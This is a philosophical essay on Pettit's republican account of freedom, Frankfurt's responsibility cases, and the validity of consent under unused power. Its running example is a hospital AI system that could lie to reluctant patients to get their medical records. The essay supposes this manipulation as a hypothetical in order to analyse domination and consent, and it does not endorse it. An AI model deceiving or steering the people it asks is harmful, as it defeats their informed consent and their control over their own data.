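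The ruling group fails the tough-luck test, since everyone knows why the others always lose. The wise ruler is a harder case for Pettit. His subjects have excellent reason to think that his will is neither hostile nor indifferent to them, so when one of them loses a field, the loss does seem to be tough luck. Pettit can say that these reasons depend on the ruler's character and that a constitution has to supply better ones. But then the demand for control rests on the earlier argument about goodwill, and the test doesn't independently support it.

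The test is better at showing when equal votes fall short. In a democracy where alliances shift from one issue to the next, a voter should have less than an even chance of being on the losing side of any decision. If the votes were independent, she would lose ten in a row less than once in a thousand times. A religious minority that has lost its last ten votes on where it may build, teach and bury its dead can reasonably conclude that its losses are not due to luck. Arnold and Harris object more generally that equal votes provide only a fair procedure, which can still produce laws that dominate.

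According to the Encyclopedia, critics also ask whether an equal share of control is control at all. In a country of ten million voters, each has a ten-millionth share, which isn't control of the state in any ordinary sense. Pettit could answer that the voters together constrain the state a great deal and that none has more say than another. This answer makes sense for taxes and roads, which a country has to decide on together. But the critics suspect that it replaces control with a fair share of control, and fairness is a moral idea of the kind Pettit meant to keep out of his definition.

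An equal share of control makes much less sense for decisions that belong to one person. Suppose the hospital's thousand patients vote on when its system may mislead people who refuse to share their records, and 900 approve. The patient had an equal vote and may have lost fairly. But on Pettit's 1997 account, a private party's interference has to track the interests she herself avows, so the vote leaves the hospital's power over her records uncontrolled.

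## Being responsible for a choice and being free in it

The patient may think the question of control is beside the point. She agreed because she wanted the research to succeed, and she would have agreed if the hospital had owned no AI system. A famous example in Frankfurt's (1969) *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* seems to support her. Frankfurt describes a man who couldn't have avoided doing what he did, although nobody made him do it, and argues that he is fully responsible for it. If an unused power to control someone makes no difference to their responsibility, why should it make any difference to their freedom?

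### Black and Jones

Frankfurt argues against the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action he couldn't have avoided. The principle seems obvious because a threat or hypnosis usually both makes a person act and leaves him no alternative. Frankfurt thinks such pressure excuses him only if it made him act. In one example, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the action. But if he would have given in to the threat and in fact acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt holds him as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

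Somebody could object that Jones might still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black, an excellent judge of such things, sees that Jones will decide differently, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wishes. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, which might be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. In fact, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

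Frankfurt concludes that Jones bears exactly the responsibility he would have borne without Black. The reasoning works by subtraction.

1. Because Black was ready to step in, Jones couldn't have done otherwise.
2. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
3. So the fact that he couldn't have done otherwise doesn't help to explain what he did.
4. A fact that doesn't help to explain an action has no bearing on whether the person is responsible for it.
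5. So Jones is responsible, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

Frankfurt instead proposes a weaker principle, that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only* because he couldn't have done otherwise.

Philosophers still dispute the example. One reply, which the lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* call the "flicker of freedom", is that Jones did have a small alternative, because Black has to watch for some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign. Alvarez argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'* that all such examples share a conceptual flaw.

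A republican doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Black has power over Jones whoever is right about responsibility. Even the flicker doesn't make Jones freer. The patient could have begun to lean towards refusing, but that isn't the same as refusing, because the hospital could have reversed the leaning at will.

### Black beside the doorkeeper

Black resembles Pettit's doorkeeper, who could shut any door but leaves them all open, though they differ in some respects.

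| | Black | The doorkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| What he could do | Make Jones decide and act as he wishes | Shut any door |
| What he wants | One particular action | Perhaps nothing in particular |
| Whether he would step in | Certainly, if Jones leaned the other way | Only if he felt like it |
| Whether he must foresee the choice | Yes, because he acts before Jones decides | No, he can wait until she reaches for a door |
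| What he in fact does | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether the other person is responsible for the choice | Yes, on Frankfurt's view | Yes, on the same reasoning |
| Whether the other person is free, for a republican | No | No |

If anything, Black has more control than the doorkeeper, because in Pettit's terms Black's control is active and the doorkeeper's is only standby. Frankfurt himself writes of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him," and allows only that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. A republican could accept both statements as they stand.

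The two verdicts are compatible because responsibility concerns what moved the patient to agree, while freedom concerns whose will the outcome depended on. Suppose her records reveal an inherited illness, and her brother, who wanted it kept secret, reproaches her for sharing them. She has since learned what the system could have done. Telling him that the hospital would have got her agreement anyway would be a poor excuse, since that isn't why she agreed. But she can still complain to the hospital that it had arranged matters so that her refusal wouldn't have stood.

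Frankfurt's footnotes offer a way to check that responsibility and social freedom are separate questions. He says that anyone troubled by Black's presence may replace him with a machine programmed to do the same, or with natural forces that involve no will at all. Jones's responsibility is the same in every version, but on Pettit's account Jones's social freedom is not, because natural forces can't dominate anyone. If some quirk of Jones's brain would have stopped him from deciding otherwise, he may have lacked an ability, but nobody had power over his choice.

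Even actual interference can leave a person fully responsible for her choice. If the hospital had written to every patient threatening a longer wait for anyone who refused, it would have interfered with them all. A patient who had already decided to agree and ignored the letter would be less free than before but still fully responsible for agreeing.

### Pettit's earlier theory

Pettit now separates social freedom from free will, but in *A Theory of Freedom* (2001) he tried to give one account of both. He argued there that a person is free exactly to the extent that she is fit to be held responsible. She is fully fit if she would fully deserve blame for anything bad she did and praise for anything good. Duress and coercion reduce her freedom because they excuse her. According to the review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Pettit denies that a person can have fitness for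 responsibility without freedom or freedom without fitness, or even have them to different degrees.

Frankfurt's example is a problem for this theory. If Jones is fully responsible, and freedom is simply fitness to be held responsible, then Black has taken no freedom from him, which a republican can't accept.

Pettit might answer that fitness to be held responsible depends on the whole choice, not just the action Jones performed. He writes that a person who is fit must be able to refrain because she sees that she ought to. With Black waiting, Jones could not have refrained even if he had seen that he ought to, so he was not fully fit. But then Pettit must either let Black's unused power partly excuse Jones, which seems wrong, or accept that Jones deserves full blame without being fully fit, which weakens the link between responsibility and fitness that the theory needs.

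The book also contains a different answer. According to the review, Pettit holds that an agent can be fit to be held responsible because he is the type of agent who responds to reasons, whatever events led up to his action. His chapter *The Capacity to Have Done Otherwise*, published the same year, has a subtitle that calls his view "agent-centred", which suggests a similar approach. Jones responds to reasons whether or not Black is nearby, so on this answer he is fully responsible, but then by the book's equation he is also fully free.

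The review gives a separate reason to doubt that being free in a choice is the same as being responsible for it. A person whose mind is divided may feel that an action isn't really her own, and to that extent be less free in it, even when the division is far too slight for anyone to excuse her. It seems better to let responsibility and freedom vary separately, as Pettit's later essay allows. The later view is less unified, but under it both Jones and the patient can be responsible for what they did and unfree in doing it.

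"Free" has another meaning. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen recalls that teachers in the 1960s taught students that to do something freely was to do it and to have been able to do otherwise. By that definition, a flood can make someone's staying at home unfree. A republican who calls the patient unfree doesn't mean that she lacked free will in this sense, let alone that some earlier cause determined her answer.

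### Foreseeing an answer and changing it

Black can both foresee what Jones will decide and change it, but only the ability to change it is a power over Jones. The table shows the four ways of having or lacking these abilities in the patient's case. It assumes that the system would change her answer by means that count as interference, that nobody controls the hospital's use of the system, and that the hospital knows what the system can do.

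| | The system can change her answer | The system can't change her answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It can foresee her answer** | She is dominated, even if it holds back only because it foresees a yes | She is predictable but not dominated |
| **It can't foresee her answer** | She is dominated, because it can wait for a no and then act | She is neither predictable nor dominated |

*Foresight without power.* Frankfurt imagines that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide on one option and never when he was about to decide on the other. Anybody who had noticed this could predict his decisions, but most such observers could do nothing to change them. Frankfurt adds that the prediction requires only a link between an early phase of a decision and a later one, so not everything Jones does has to be determined in advance. A patient may dislike being so easy to read and have a complaint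 about privacy, but nobody has removed an option or is in a position to remove one.

A forecast can still encourage a hospital to misuse other powers. If the hospital were sure a patient would agree, it might copy her records without asking, which would take away her option of refusing. But its power to do that would come from already holding the records, not from the forecast. The hospital might also ask only the patients it expected to agree. It would then get their agreement without changing anyone's mind, and the patients it never asked would keep their records private. This could bias the research, since willing patients may differ from the rest, but it wouldn't dominate the people left out.

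Black needs to predict Jones's choice because he has to act before Jones decides. The hospital usually doesn't need a prediction, since it can ask again after a patient has said no. A patient's unpredictability therefore gives her little protection. It would matter more if the system could speak to each patient only once, before she had shown any inclination. The hospital would then have to choose between steering some patients who would have agreed anyway and letting some refusals through. It could still interfere with each of them, so a republican should say that it dominates them all.

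A system that can neither foresee a patient's answer nor change it might be an electronic form that records a yes or a no. No one dominates her through this form, though someone might in another way, for instance if her doctor could punish a refusal.

In this case, the hospital's system leaves the patient alone because it foresees that she will agree. The forecast explains why the hospital doesn't use its power over her, but it doesn't limit that power, even though there is no refusal to overcome. A kindly master may stay kind when his slave disagrees with him, but this hospital would have used its power as soon as the patient disagreed. She didn't know that she would be left alone only if she agreed.

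Many liberals should reach the same verdict if the hospital has set the system to act on its forecasts. Take the earlier group of 100 patients, 70 willing and 30 reluctant, and suppose the forecast is right nine times in ten for both kinds. The system will steer 27 of the reluctant patients and, by mistake, 7 of the willing ones. If the steering always works, a patient who wants to refuse has only a one in ten chance of doing so. A patient's freedom to refuse is therefore small by Carter and Kramer's probability measure too, even if she never wants to refuse. The liberal and the republican disagree only if the hospital could steer patients but has no plan to.

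### Whether anything was lost

Frankfurt's subtraction can also be used against republicans. Without the system's unused power, the patient would have given the same answer for the same reasons, and the researchers would have received the same records, so it is hard to see what she has lost.

One reply is that the objection proves too much. If the hospital had secretly disabled the "no" button, everything would also have happened as it did, yet most people would think the patient had lost something. A determined critic can say that disabling the button was disrespectful, and reckless because the hospital didn't know she would agree, but that she lost nothing by it. That critic must agree with Hobbes, against Berlin, that losing an option you don't want doesn't make you less free, and so rejects more than republicanism.

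A republican might say instead that the outcome didn't depend on her reasons, since she would have ended up sharing her records whatever they were. That is true, but her reasons still led her to agree, even though something else would have done so if they hadn't. Similarly, the mains supply lights a hospital's wards even when there is a backup generator.

Whether she has a complaint depends on who installed the backup. If she had known that she tends to panic over forms and had asked the hospital beforehand to hold her to a yes if she wavered, her reasons would still have had a backup, and she still couldn't easily have refused on the day. Yet she would have no complaint, just as Pettit's drinker has none against the neighbour who keeps his key at his request. So her loss in the actual case must be the authority to settle the question, which the hospital took for itself without asking her,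 and not the missing alternative.

An idea in Pettit's 2001 book helps to explain why someone might value that authority even when she gets what she wants. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, being a free person in relation to others depends partly on whether they treat her as worth reasoning with. People who reason together on these terms may change one another's minds. The patient seemed to take part in such a conversation when she listened to the system's explanation and gave an answer, but the hospital had the power to disregard her answer if it was no.

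The willing patient's loss may be small. A reluctant patient whom the system actually steers loses much more, because she also ends up doing something she had reason not to do. A critic who cares only about how people's lives go, and not about who has the final say in them, will still think the willing patient lost nothing. But Frankfurt's example gives this critic no further support, because it concerns what Jones can be blamed for, and the willing patient isn't asking to be excused.

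## Whether consent given under a power to steer is dominated

Even if the patient was unfree when she answered, the hospital may still have her permission. Consent differs from most choices because its purpose is to change what somebody else may do. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, explain consent as a way of permitting conduct that a person would otherwise have a right against. They follow convention in calling consent "valid" when the permission is genuine. A surgeon who cuts into a patient with her valid consent doesn't violate her rights, but the same cut without it would be an assault.

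Someone who thinks that domination spoils consent can argue as follows.

1. Agreeing or refusing to share her records is a choice.
2. If another agent has an uncontrolled power to interfere in a choice, the choice is dominated, whether or not the agent uses the power.
3. The hospital, through its system, had such a power over this choice.
4. So the patient's consent was dominated.
5. A dominated consent gives no permission.
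6. So the hospital has no permission to share her records.

The reasoning would be the same if the system itself held the power. Anyone who agrees with Carter and Kramer about unused powers will reject step 2 and need not consider the other steps. A republican accepts step 2, but steps 1 and 3 need some care, and step 5 is open to serious doubt.

### What she chose between

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that consent can mean a state of mind or something a person does. People don't choose to be willing in the way they choose to press a button, so step 1 would be doubtful if consent were only a state of mind. But medicine also requires some outward sign, and patients choose whether to give it, even if the sign is only not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

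Her options are harder to identify. Suppose the hospital could copy her records whatever she said. She could still say no, but on Pettit's way of telling options apart, refusing and being heeded is a different option from refusing and being ignored, because the difference matters to her. The hospital could therefore interfere in her choice by disregarding her refusal, just as it could by lying to talk her out of refusing. Step 1 still holds, but a hospital can now dominate a consent in two ways, through the power to steer her or the power to ignore her refusal. Since its staff already hold the records, protecting her from steering would do little for her if they could ignore a no.

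Step 3 depends on the conditions for holding an uncontrolled power to interfere. Suppose the hospital met them and the system would have lied about who would see the records.

Milder means of steering raise a different problem for the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who makes a prognosis sound more hopeful by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end, and leaves open how far such manipulation invalidates consent. If a patient's consent can remain valid when the doctor does this, it can surely remain valid when the doctor could do it but doesn't. So step 5 is plausible at most for powers whose use would invalidate consent, such as the power to lie about who sees the records.

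### Whether a dominated consent is void

Step 4 is about the patient's position when she answered, not how she reached her answer, so we need a further argument to show that her position affects the permission she gave. There are at least four views about this, and two other cases help to test them.

In one case, a surgeon runs a remote clinic without oversight. He accurately explains a knee operation to a patient, and she agrees because her knee hurts. He could have exaggerated the danger of waiting, and she would never have found out. In another case, an employer who may dismiss his staff at will asks a clerk to work on Sunday, and she agrees because she wants the extra pay.

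| View of a dominated consent | The patient | The surgeon | The employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | The hospital may not share her records | He assaults her by operating | He has no permission to put her on the Sunday shift |
| Valid, but wrongly obtained | The hospital may share them, but wronged her in how it asked | He may operate, but wronged her if he had a lie ready | He may rely on her yes, but some requests would be wrong to make |
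| Valid, but weak evidence | Outsiders can't tell from her yes that she was willing | Another doctor should ask her too | Her yes shows little about what she wants |
| Valid, with a complaint against the institution alone | She may object that the hospital keeps such a power | She may object that the health service leaves him unsupervised | She may object to the law on dismissal |

The best case for calling the patient's consent void starts from coercion. According to *Consenting under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin 2023), everyone agrees that if one person coerces another into agreeing to something with him, the consent is invalid and he may not act on it. One possible explanation is that the victim would have said yes whatever she wanted. That was also true of the patient, so on this explanation her consent is invalid too.

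But even if a hospital can get a patient to say "yes", it doesn't follow that it can get her valid consent. *Flawed Consent* makes the general point that saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary nor sufficient for morally effective consent. If the system had lied to a reluctant patient, she would have said yes, but her consent would have been invalid.

| What she leans towards | What the system does | What she says | Whether the hospital has permission |
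|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Explains accurately | Yes | Yes |
| No | Lies to her | Yes | No |

The hospital would have got the records in either row, but whether it had permission to share them depended on her. Similarly, a smaller boy may lend his bicycle to a bigger boy who could have taken it. The bigger boy isn't a thief, because the smaller boy wanted to lend it. If the smaller boy had refused, the bigger boy's strength would not have given him the right to ride it.

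This sort of control over a permission determines whether the hospital has violated her right over the records, which is the question in step 5. It does so even if the records leave the building either way, though someone who thinks her consent void could answer that the control is then worth little. It is certainly worth less than being able to keep the records.

Step 5 also has harsh consequences for people who live under somebody else's power. Suppose a slave breaks her arm and asks a passing doctor to set it. The doctor has no power over her, but her master could have forbidden the treatment or forced her to agree to it, so her consent is dominated. If dominated consent gave no permission, the doctor would wrong her by setting her arm as she asked. She could not permit anyone to do anything, and so would lose one of the few powers her master has left her.

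A defender could limit step 5 to powers held by the person who receives the consent. Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which a third party actually coerces someone into consenting. Bajaj and Tomlin report that several have recently argued that such consent can be fully valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hard case for that view, in which a patient agrees to give up a kidney only because her family coerces her, and there are widely recognised reasons against taking the kidney. Those reasons disappear if her family could have coerced her but she wanted to give it anyway.

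Even the limited version of step 5 implies that the unsupervised surgeon in the remote clinic assaults everyone whose knee he repairs, however honest he is. Surgeons normally answer to courts and licensing bodies, so a republican could fairly say that most patients' consents aren't dominated, but this surgeon answers to neither. Most people would think that he needs an inspector but that his patients can still consent.

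The clerk's consent seems closer to void if she would much rather stay at home on Sunday and agrees only because she is afraid of losing her job, though her employer has said nothing about dismissal. His power then explains her answer even though he hasn't used it. Calling her consent void still seems too strong if he has no idea that she is afraid, but it doesn't seem fully valid if he is counting on her fear. Perhaps validity comes in degrees, and consent like hers makes acting on it less wrong but not entirely permissible. Bajaj and Tomlin use the phrase "partial validity" for their own account of consent under coercion. But the patient didn't know about the system's power and wasn't afraid of it, so even this weaker verdict doesn't apply to her.

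### Wrong in the asking

Rees and Ichikawa argue that a person can validly consent and still suffer a serious wrong. One of their examples is Taylor, a twenty-year-old student whose professor notices her infatuation with him and encourages it until they begin a secret affair. They hold that she consents and that he seriously wrongs her.

Many people instead explain the wrong by saying that consent is impossible between such unequal parties. Rees and Ichikawa quote one source's claim that "a power imbalance negates consent". They reply that everyone in the debate regards sex without consent as rape, yet even people who want universities to ban such affairs seldom call for the professor's prosecution. They also think this explanation harms the people it is meant to help, because Taylor would have to either deny that he wronged her or deny that she acted as a full agent, which they call "agential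 demotion".

The professor manipulated Taylor, but the hospital did nothing to steer the patient. Someone who thinks the manipulation invalidated Taylor's consent can therefore still accept the patient's. The worry about demotion also applies to the patient, at least in part. A critic could say that voiding her consent reflects badly on the hospital and not on her competence. But she would still be told that her answer didn't count, even though she understood the question and meant what she said.

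If the hospital wronged the patient, it must have done so in how it asked. If it had set its system to lie to anyone who leaned towards refusing, it asked her a question to which it would accept only one answer. The same is true of a surgeon who had a lie ready. But if the surgeon was merely able to lie, it is hard to see what was wrong with his question, since he can't make himself unable to. A hospital can limit its software, so it has less excuse for keeping the ability. What an employer may ask a clerk depends on whether the request concerns her work. He has the power to dismiss her, but asking her to work a Sunday shift is an ordinary part of employing her. If he asked for her medical records or a donation to his election campaign, he would be bringing that power into matters that are none of his business.

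On this view, sharing the records wouldn't violate the patient's right, because she gave permission. The hospital would still owe her an account of what it had been prepared to do, and a chance to reconsider. Rees and Ichikawa argue that a person is better placed than others to know whether she is consenting, and to know that somebody is mistreating her, but not to know that nobody is. So even if the patient is satisfied, she can be right that she agreed and mistaken that the hospital treated her properly.

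### What her yes tells other people

An auditor who reads the patient's file sees only a yes, and a lie to a reluctant patient would have left the same entry. How much the yes shows depends on three quantities. Let *w* be the share of patients who are willing before anyone tries to steer them, *p* the chance that the hospital would steer a reluctant patient, and *s* the chance that steering works. If the system leaves willing patients alone, the share of yeses that come from willing patients is

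*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *p* × *s*)

In the earlier group of 100 patients, 70 were willing, so *w* is 0.7.

| Chance that the hospital steers a reluctant patient (*p*) | Chance that steering works (*s*) | Share of yeses from willing patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

In the last row, the auditor learns nothing from a yes, because 70% of the patients were willing to begin with. In the top row, the hospital has just as much power over reluctant patients but never uses it, and every yes is reliable. So a yes is weak evidence because the hospital is likely to use its power, not because it has that power. Liberals can accept this, because it doesn't depend on the republican idea that an unused power matters in itself.

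The auditor can't always solve the problem by asking patients afterwards whether they were happy to agree. A patient who believed a lie will sincerely say that she was. Someone would have to tell her who really sees the records and then ask again. Similarly, the surgeon's patient needs another doctor's opinion of the operation, not just another form to sign. The clerk knows whether she wants to work on Sunday but may not feel safe telling anyone.

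### A complaint with nobody to blame

Pettit now separates having a complaint about domination from having someone to blame. In his 2026 paper, he says that every injustice supports a complaint against some agent, but that the agent may be a bystander who can put things right, as the state often is. He warns against turning complaints into indictments, because this suggests that the job of politics is to censure wrongdoers, when it should be to understand and rebuild institutions.

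This fits the clerk who wants her Sunday shift. Her employer did nothing wrong by asking, and she can still object to a law that lets him dismiss her for saying no. It also fits the surgeon, who may want someone to inspect his clinic. The research group that receives the patient's records also did nothing wrong if it didn't know about the system's power.

The hospital's position is different, because it both asked the question and could have removed the power. If it learned only last week that its software can persuade people with lies, and hasn't had time to change it, her complaint is about an arrangement that needs fixing. If it has known for a year and kept the ability in case it proved useful, she can reasonably blame the hospital.

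So a person could hold that the patient's consent was valid, that her yes was poor evidence for an auditor, and that the hospital wronged her by being ready to lie. These claims are compatible because they are about different questions. Only the view that her consent was void is incompatible with holding all three, and the unused power doesn't seem enough to void her consent.

### Consent as a control

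The hospital might argue that it didn't dominate her because her consent was itself a control on its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reason for requiring informed consent, which bioethicists rarely explore. The requirement helps protect patients from their doctors' arbitrary control. Patients depend on doctors who know far more than they do, and a doctor who needs a patient's consent can't simply do as he pleases. The Encyclopedia objects that we would still expect doctors to ask for consent even if others watched them too closely for them to mistreat anyone with impunity. This objection shows that consent has other purposes, but not that it never works as a control.

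The patient's consent doesn't control the hospital's power to steer the patient's choice, because the hospital can use that power to obtain the consent.

1. A check controls a power only if it would hold the power back when its holder wanted to use it against her wishes.
2. The proposed check is that the hospital may not have her records unless she says yes.
3. The hospital can use its power to make her say yes.
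4. So the check would never stop the hospital from getting the records.
5. So her yes doesn't control the hospital's power.

Requiring a colleague's signature for every payment does not effectively control a treasurer who can forge it. Even if the colleague was glad to sign this cheque and the payment is proper, the treasurer could have made it without the colleague's agreement.

Asking the patient for a second consent doesn't help. Suppose the system also asks whether it may use any means it likes to change her mind if she refuses. If she leans towards no, it can lie to her about that question as well, and about any later question on whether it may ask for such permission. Her answers can control the hospital only if there is at least one that the system can't steer.

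This doesn't make a sincere answer invalid. If she really is content for the system to try anything, she may have given the hospital permission to steer her. But she has set no limits on the hospital, and it could have got the same answer from somebody who objected. Permission changes what the hospital may rightly do, but she would need control to limit what it can do if it stops caring about what is right.

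Pettit (2019) draws a similar distinction for governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. He compares three ways of preventing a state from imposing an independent will on its citizens. Each citizen might consent to the state, the citizens might command it together, or they might share equally in control that constrains what it does. He argues that only control ensures that individuals aren't dominated, and that a legitimate state doesn't need each citizen's consent. The patient's case differs because decisions about her records are hers alone, so the hospital needs both her permission and some control on its power.

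### The key and the crisis card

Consent given before the power exists can show that a person controls an arrangement when consent given under the power would not. Pettit's drinker handed over the key on his own terms, when his neighbour had no special hold over him, and he can end the arrangement if he waits a day. If she had instead persuaded him to give her the key by falsely telling him that he had broken her window while drunk, the terms would look the same, but they would serve her purposes, and his consent would no longer show that he controlled the arrangement.

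*Civic Republican Medical Ethics* applies pre-authorisation to psychiatric care. It recommends that patients who may have psychotic episodes draw up "crisis cards" with their care team, recording when the team will and won't interfere with them. The main aim is not to reduce interference. A patient might write while she is well that the team may bring her to hospital if she hasn't slept for three nights, but must call her sister first and must never give her a certain drug. If she later fights the staff who come for her, they override her refusal at that moment on terms she chose. Without the card, they might have done the same things at their own discretion.

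However, she agrees on the card with the people who may later detain her, so she may accept terms to please them. If the team alone decides when the crisis has begun, it can also use the card whenever she is difficult. An advocate who doesn't work for the team could help her write the card, and the team could need someone else to confirm that the card's conditions are met.

The patient with the records might have given an earlier consent in a letter to her family doctor, written before the hospital had its system. In it she says that universities may use her records for cancer research, that companies may not, and that nobody should ask again once she has refused. The hospital couldn't have steered her when she wrote the letter. If something also makes the hospital obey it, the letter controls the hospital's power in a way that her answer to the system can't.

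The letter has limits, because a person consents to an act under a particular description. Researchers would have to ask her again before using her medical records in a new study that combined them with location data from patients' phones. The letter also can't justify sharing the records if she now says no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a capable patient's refusal normally stands even if she has repeatedly consented before.

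A change from no to yes is harder to handle. Suppose she tells the system a company may have her records after all. If the letter still holds, she can't change her mind, and if her new answer replaces it, the system can undo the letter by steering her. She could avoid both results by making the change where the hospital can't reach, for instance with her family doctor. The doctor must also be independent, in the sense that the hospital could not have obtained a different answer had it wanted one. A doctor who works for somebody else but reads out the hospital's explanation of the study doesn't protect her if the explanation is false.

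People who take part in medical research also have a right to withdraw at any point, which they can't waive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that non-domination may explain this, because someone who waived the right would be under the researchers' arbitrary control even if she had waived it autonomously. The right gives her a check that lasts after she has signed the consent form. But if she telephones to withdraw and the hospital's system answers, it can steer her out of withdrawing just as it could have steered her into agreeing.

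### Consents that create a power

A person may consent while under someone's power, or she may give someone power over her by consenting, and neither requires the other. For example, an engineer with ten job offers may sign a contract that lets her employer dismiss her at will. Nobody had power over her decision to sign, but her employer has power over her afterwards.

| | The agreement creates no lasting uncontrolled power | The agreement creates one |
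|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has power over the decision** | She buys a bicycle from one of many shops | The engineer signs her contract |
| **Somebody has power over the decision** | The patient agrees to share her records once | A worker signs the same contract because the only employer in town has threatened his family |

Entering a contract freely doesn't give a person control over the power it creates. In Roman law, for example, Justinian's *Institutes* counts as a slave a free man over twenty who let himself be sold to share in the price. Once sold, he was as much at his master's mercy as a captive taken in war. The drinker also handed over a power voluntarily, but unlike the man who sold himself, he set its terms and kept a way to end it.

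John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom can't require that a person should be free not to be free. A republican can reach the same practical conclusion about a man who sells himself into slavery without finding anything wrong with how he decided. He may have been sober, well informed and under nobody's power. The trouble is that he tried to give away the right to refuse, not just to permit certain things until he changed his mind. He may validly consent each morning to work for someone that day, but a court that enforced a sale of all his future mornings would be putting him under a master. So the law has reason not to enforce the contract, even if his consent was perfect.

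Most employment falls well short of this, and much depends on how easily the worker can leave. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* reports the republican view that dependence increases with the cost, risk and difficulty of ending a relationship. The engineer's employer has little power over her because she can leave for another firm next week, but the same contract gives an employer great power over someone who has no other prospects.

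This is partly why Pettit is friendlier to markets than republicans' suspicion of economic power might suggest. He sees most offers as harmless to freedom, and he agrees with Adam Smith that markets can make people less dependent on any one master. But in *Freedom in the market* (2006), he also argues that republican freedom sets important limits on property, exchange and regulation. In his 2026 paper he adds that the state should support people in need, partly so that others can't use that need to push them into contracts that would leave them dominated.

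It is less clear whether a desperate person's consent to such a contract is itself dominated. On Pettit's account of offers, an employer who offers a hungry man a job doesn't seem to interfere with him. But according to *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, Lovett denies that the power to make an option worse matters more to domination than the power to make one better, and gives the example of a huge retailer dealing with its suppliers. The article itself counts some refusals to help as interference. A pharmacist interferes if he refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs, and so does a company that exploits its monopoly by raising a medicine's price enormously. Deciding who gets extra physiotherapy isn't interference, but the article argues that it can cause similar problems when a sick person has basic needs and nowhere else to go.

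If the hospital offered the patient extra physiotherapy for sharing her records, whether it had power over her choice would depend partly on which account of offers is right. The pressure to sign a contract and the power the contract creates would also require different remedies. A guaranteed income would help the hungry man refuse a bad contract, but it would do nothing about the employer's power over him if he signed.

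The patient's own consent may belong in both lower cells of the table. If her records go only to the researchers, her agreement creates little new power over her. But if the hospital also lets its system learn from them, the system may find out when she is tired, what frightens her and which doctors she trusts. Her agreement would then make her easier to steer the next time it asks, and withdrawing her records later might not erase what it had learned.

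## Whether an AI system can dominate the people it asks

In the example so far, the hospital holds the power over the patient and uses it through its AI system. But the system chooses the words, and another company probably trained it. Republicans hold that only agents can dominate, so if software can't be an agent, either some person or organisation holds the power or nobody does.

### Agency and awareness

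Under Pettit's 2026 definition, a system is an agent if it can bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, reliably though not infallibly, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A chess program seems to qualify, since it works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. The definition doesn't mention consciousness and allows for software agents, whereas Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate anyone.

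The distinction between making plans and following ready-made ones, which separates a local council from a team of lifeguards, applies to individual agents too. If the hospital's program had six stored replies, one for each common reason for refusing, it would follow ready-made plans. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to write more of it, makes its plans as it goes and can answer a worry that nobody at the hospital foresaw.

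The model's goal depends largely on its system prompt, the instructions that the hospital writes and the patient never sees. If the prompt tells the model to explain the study and record either answer, the model has no plan for turning a no into a yes. If one sentence of the prompt is changed, the same model may have such a plan. So it makes little sense to ask whether the model's goal is to get her records without specifying the prompt.

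Pettit's awareness requirement is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what it means for software to "know" that it can interfere. Suppose the system detects that this patient fears insurers, represents a false assurance about insurers as something that would persuade her, and chooses its reply on that basis. It would meet the requirement on any reading that doesn't demand consciousness. A system that writes soothing paragraphs only because its training text was full of them would not, however many patients it persuaded. Asking the system won't settle which kind it is, because a language model of either kind can write "I could change your mind." Changing the facts about the patient and checking whether the system's tactics change to suit her would be more informative.

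Someone who thinks awareness requires consciousness will say that no present system dominates anybody. That would not make the patient free, since the people who run the system may know what it can do and so may dominate the patient themselves.

### Rules without a will

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) draws an encouraging conclusion about government from the premise that software has no will. Citizens may have made a law as equals that lets the police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", and they may be able to contest each search. But the phrase is vague, so courts often defer to the officer, and ordinary people depend on the officer's judgement. Pettit accepts such discretion if people can contest it and have reason to trust whoever exercises it. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone the police have searched without consent will disagree.

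They argue as follows.

1. Only an agent with a will can dominate.
2. An automated system has no will and no intentions.
3. So when a system takes over a decision from an official, one less decision depends on somebody's will.
4. So automation reduces domination, for the same reason that the rule of law does.

They add that a system applying a fixed rule is predictable, and that nobody has reason to flatter it, since it has no moods.

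The obvious objection is that the system transmits the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for a bank whose algorithm decides on loans, if customers can't contest its decisions and had no influence over the people who adopted it. They still think, with Lovett, that a general rule set in advance is better than leaving each loan to a banker's whim. But the system is a real gain in freedom only if it comes from the people's representatives, people can challenge its decisions, and it weighs only factors that everyone can accept.

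This argument works well for the part of the hospital's system that stores the answer, because a nurse who could mislay a refusal has a power that a simple database lacks. It works badly for the part that talks to patients. Automation helped by replacing discretion with a rule that people could know in advance, but a language model writes different sentences for every patient, so the hospital couldn't publish beforehand what the system will say. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram also exempt any highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will".

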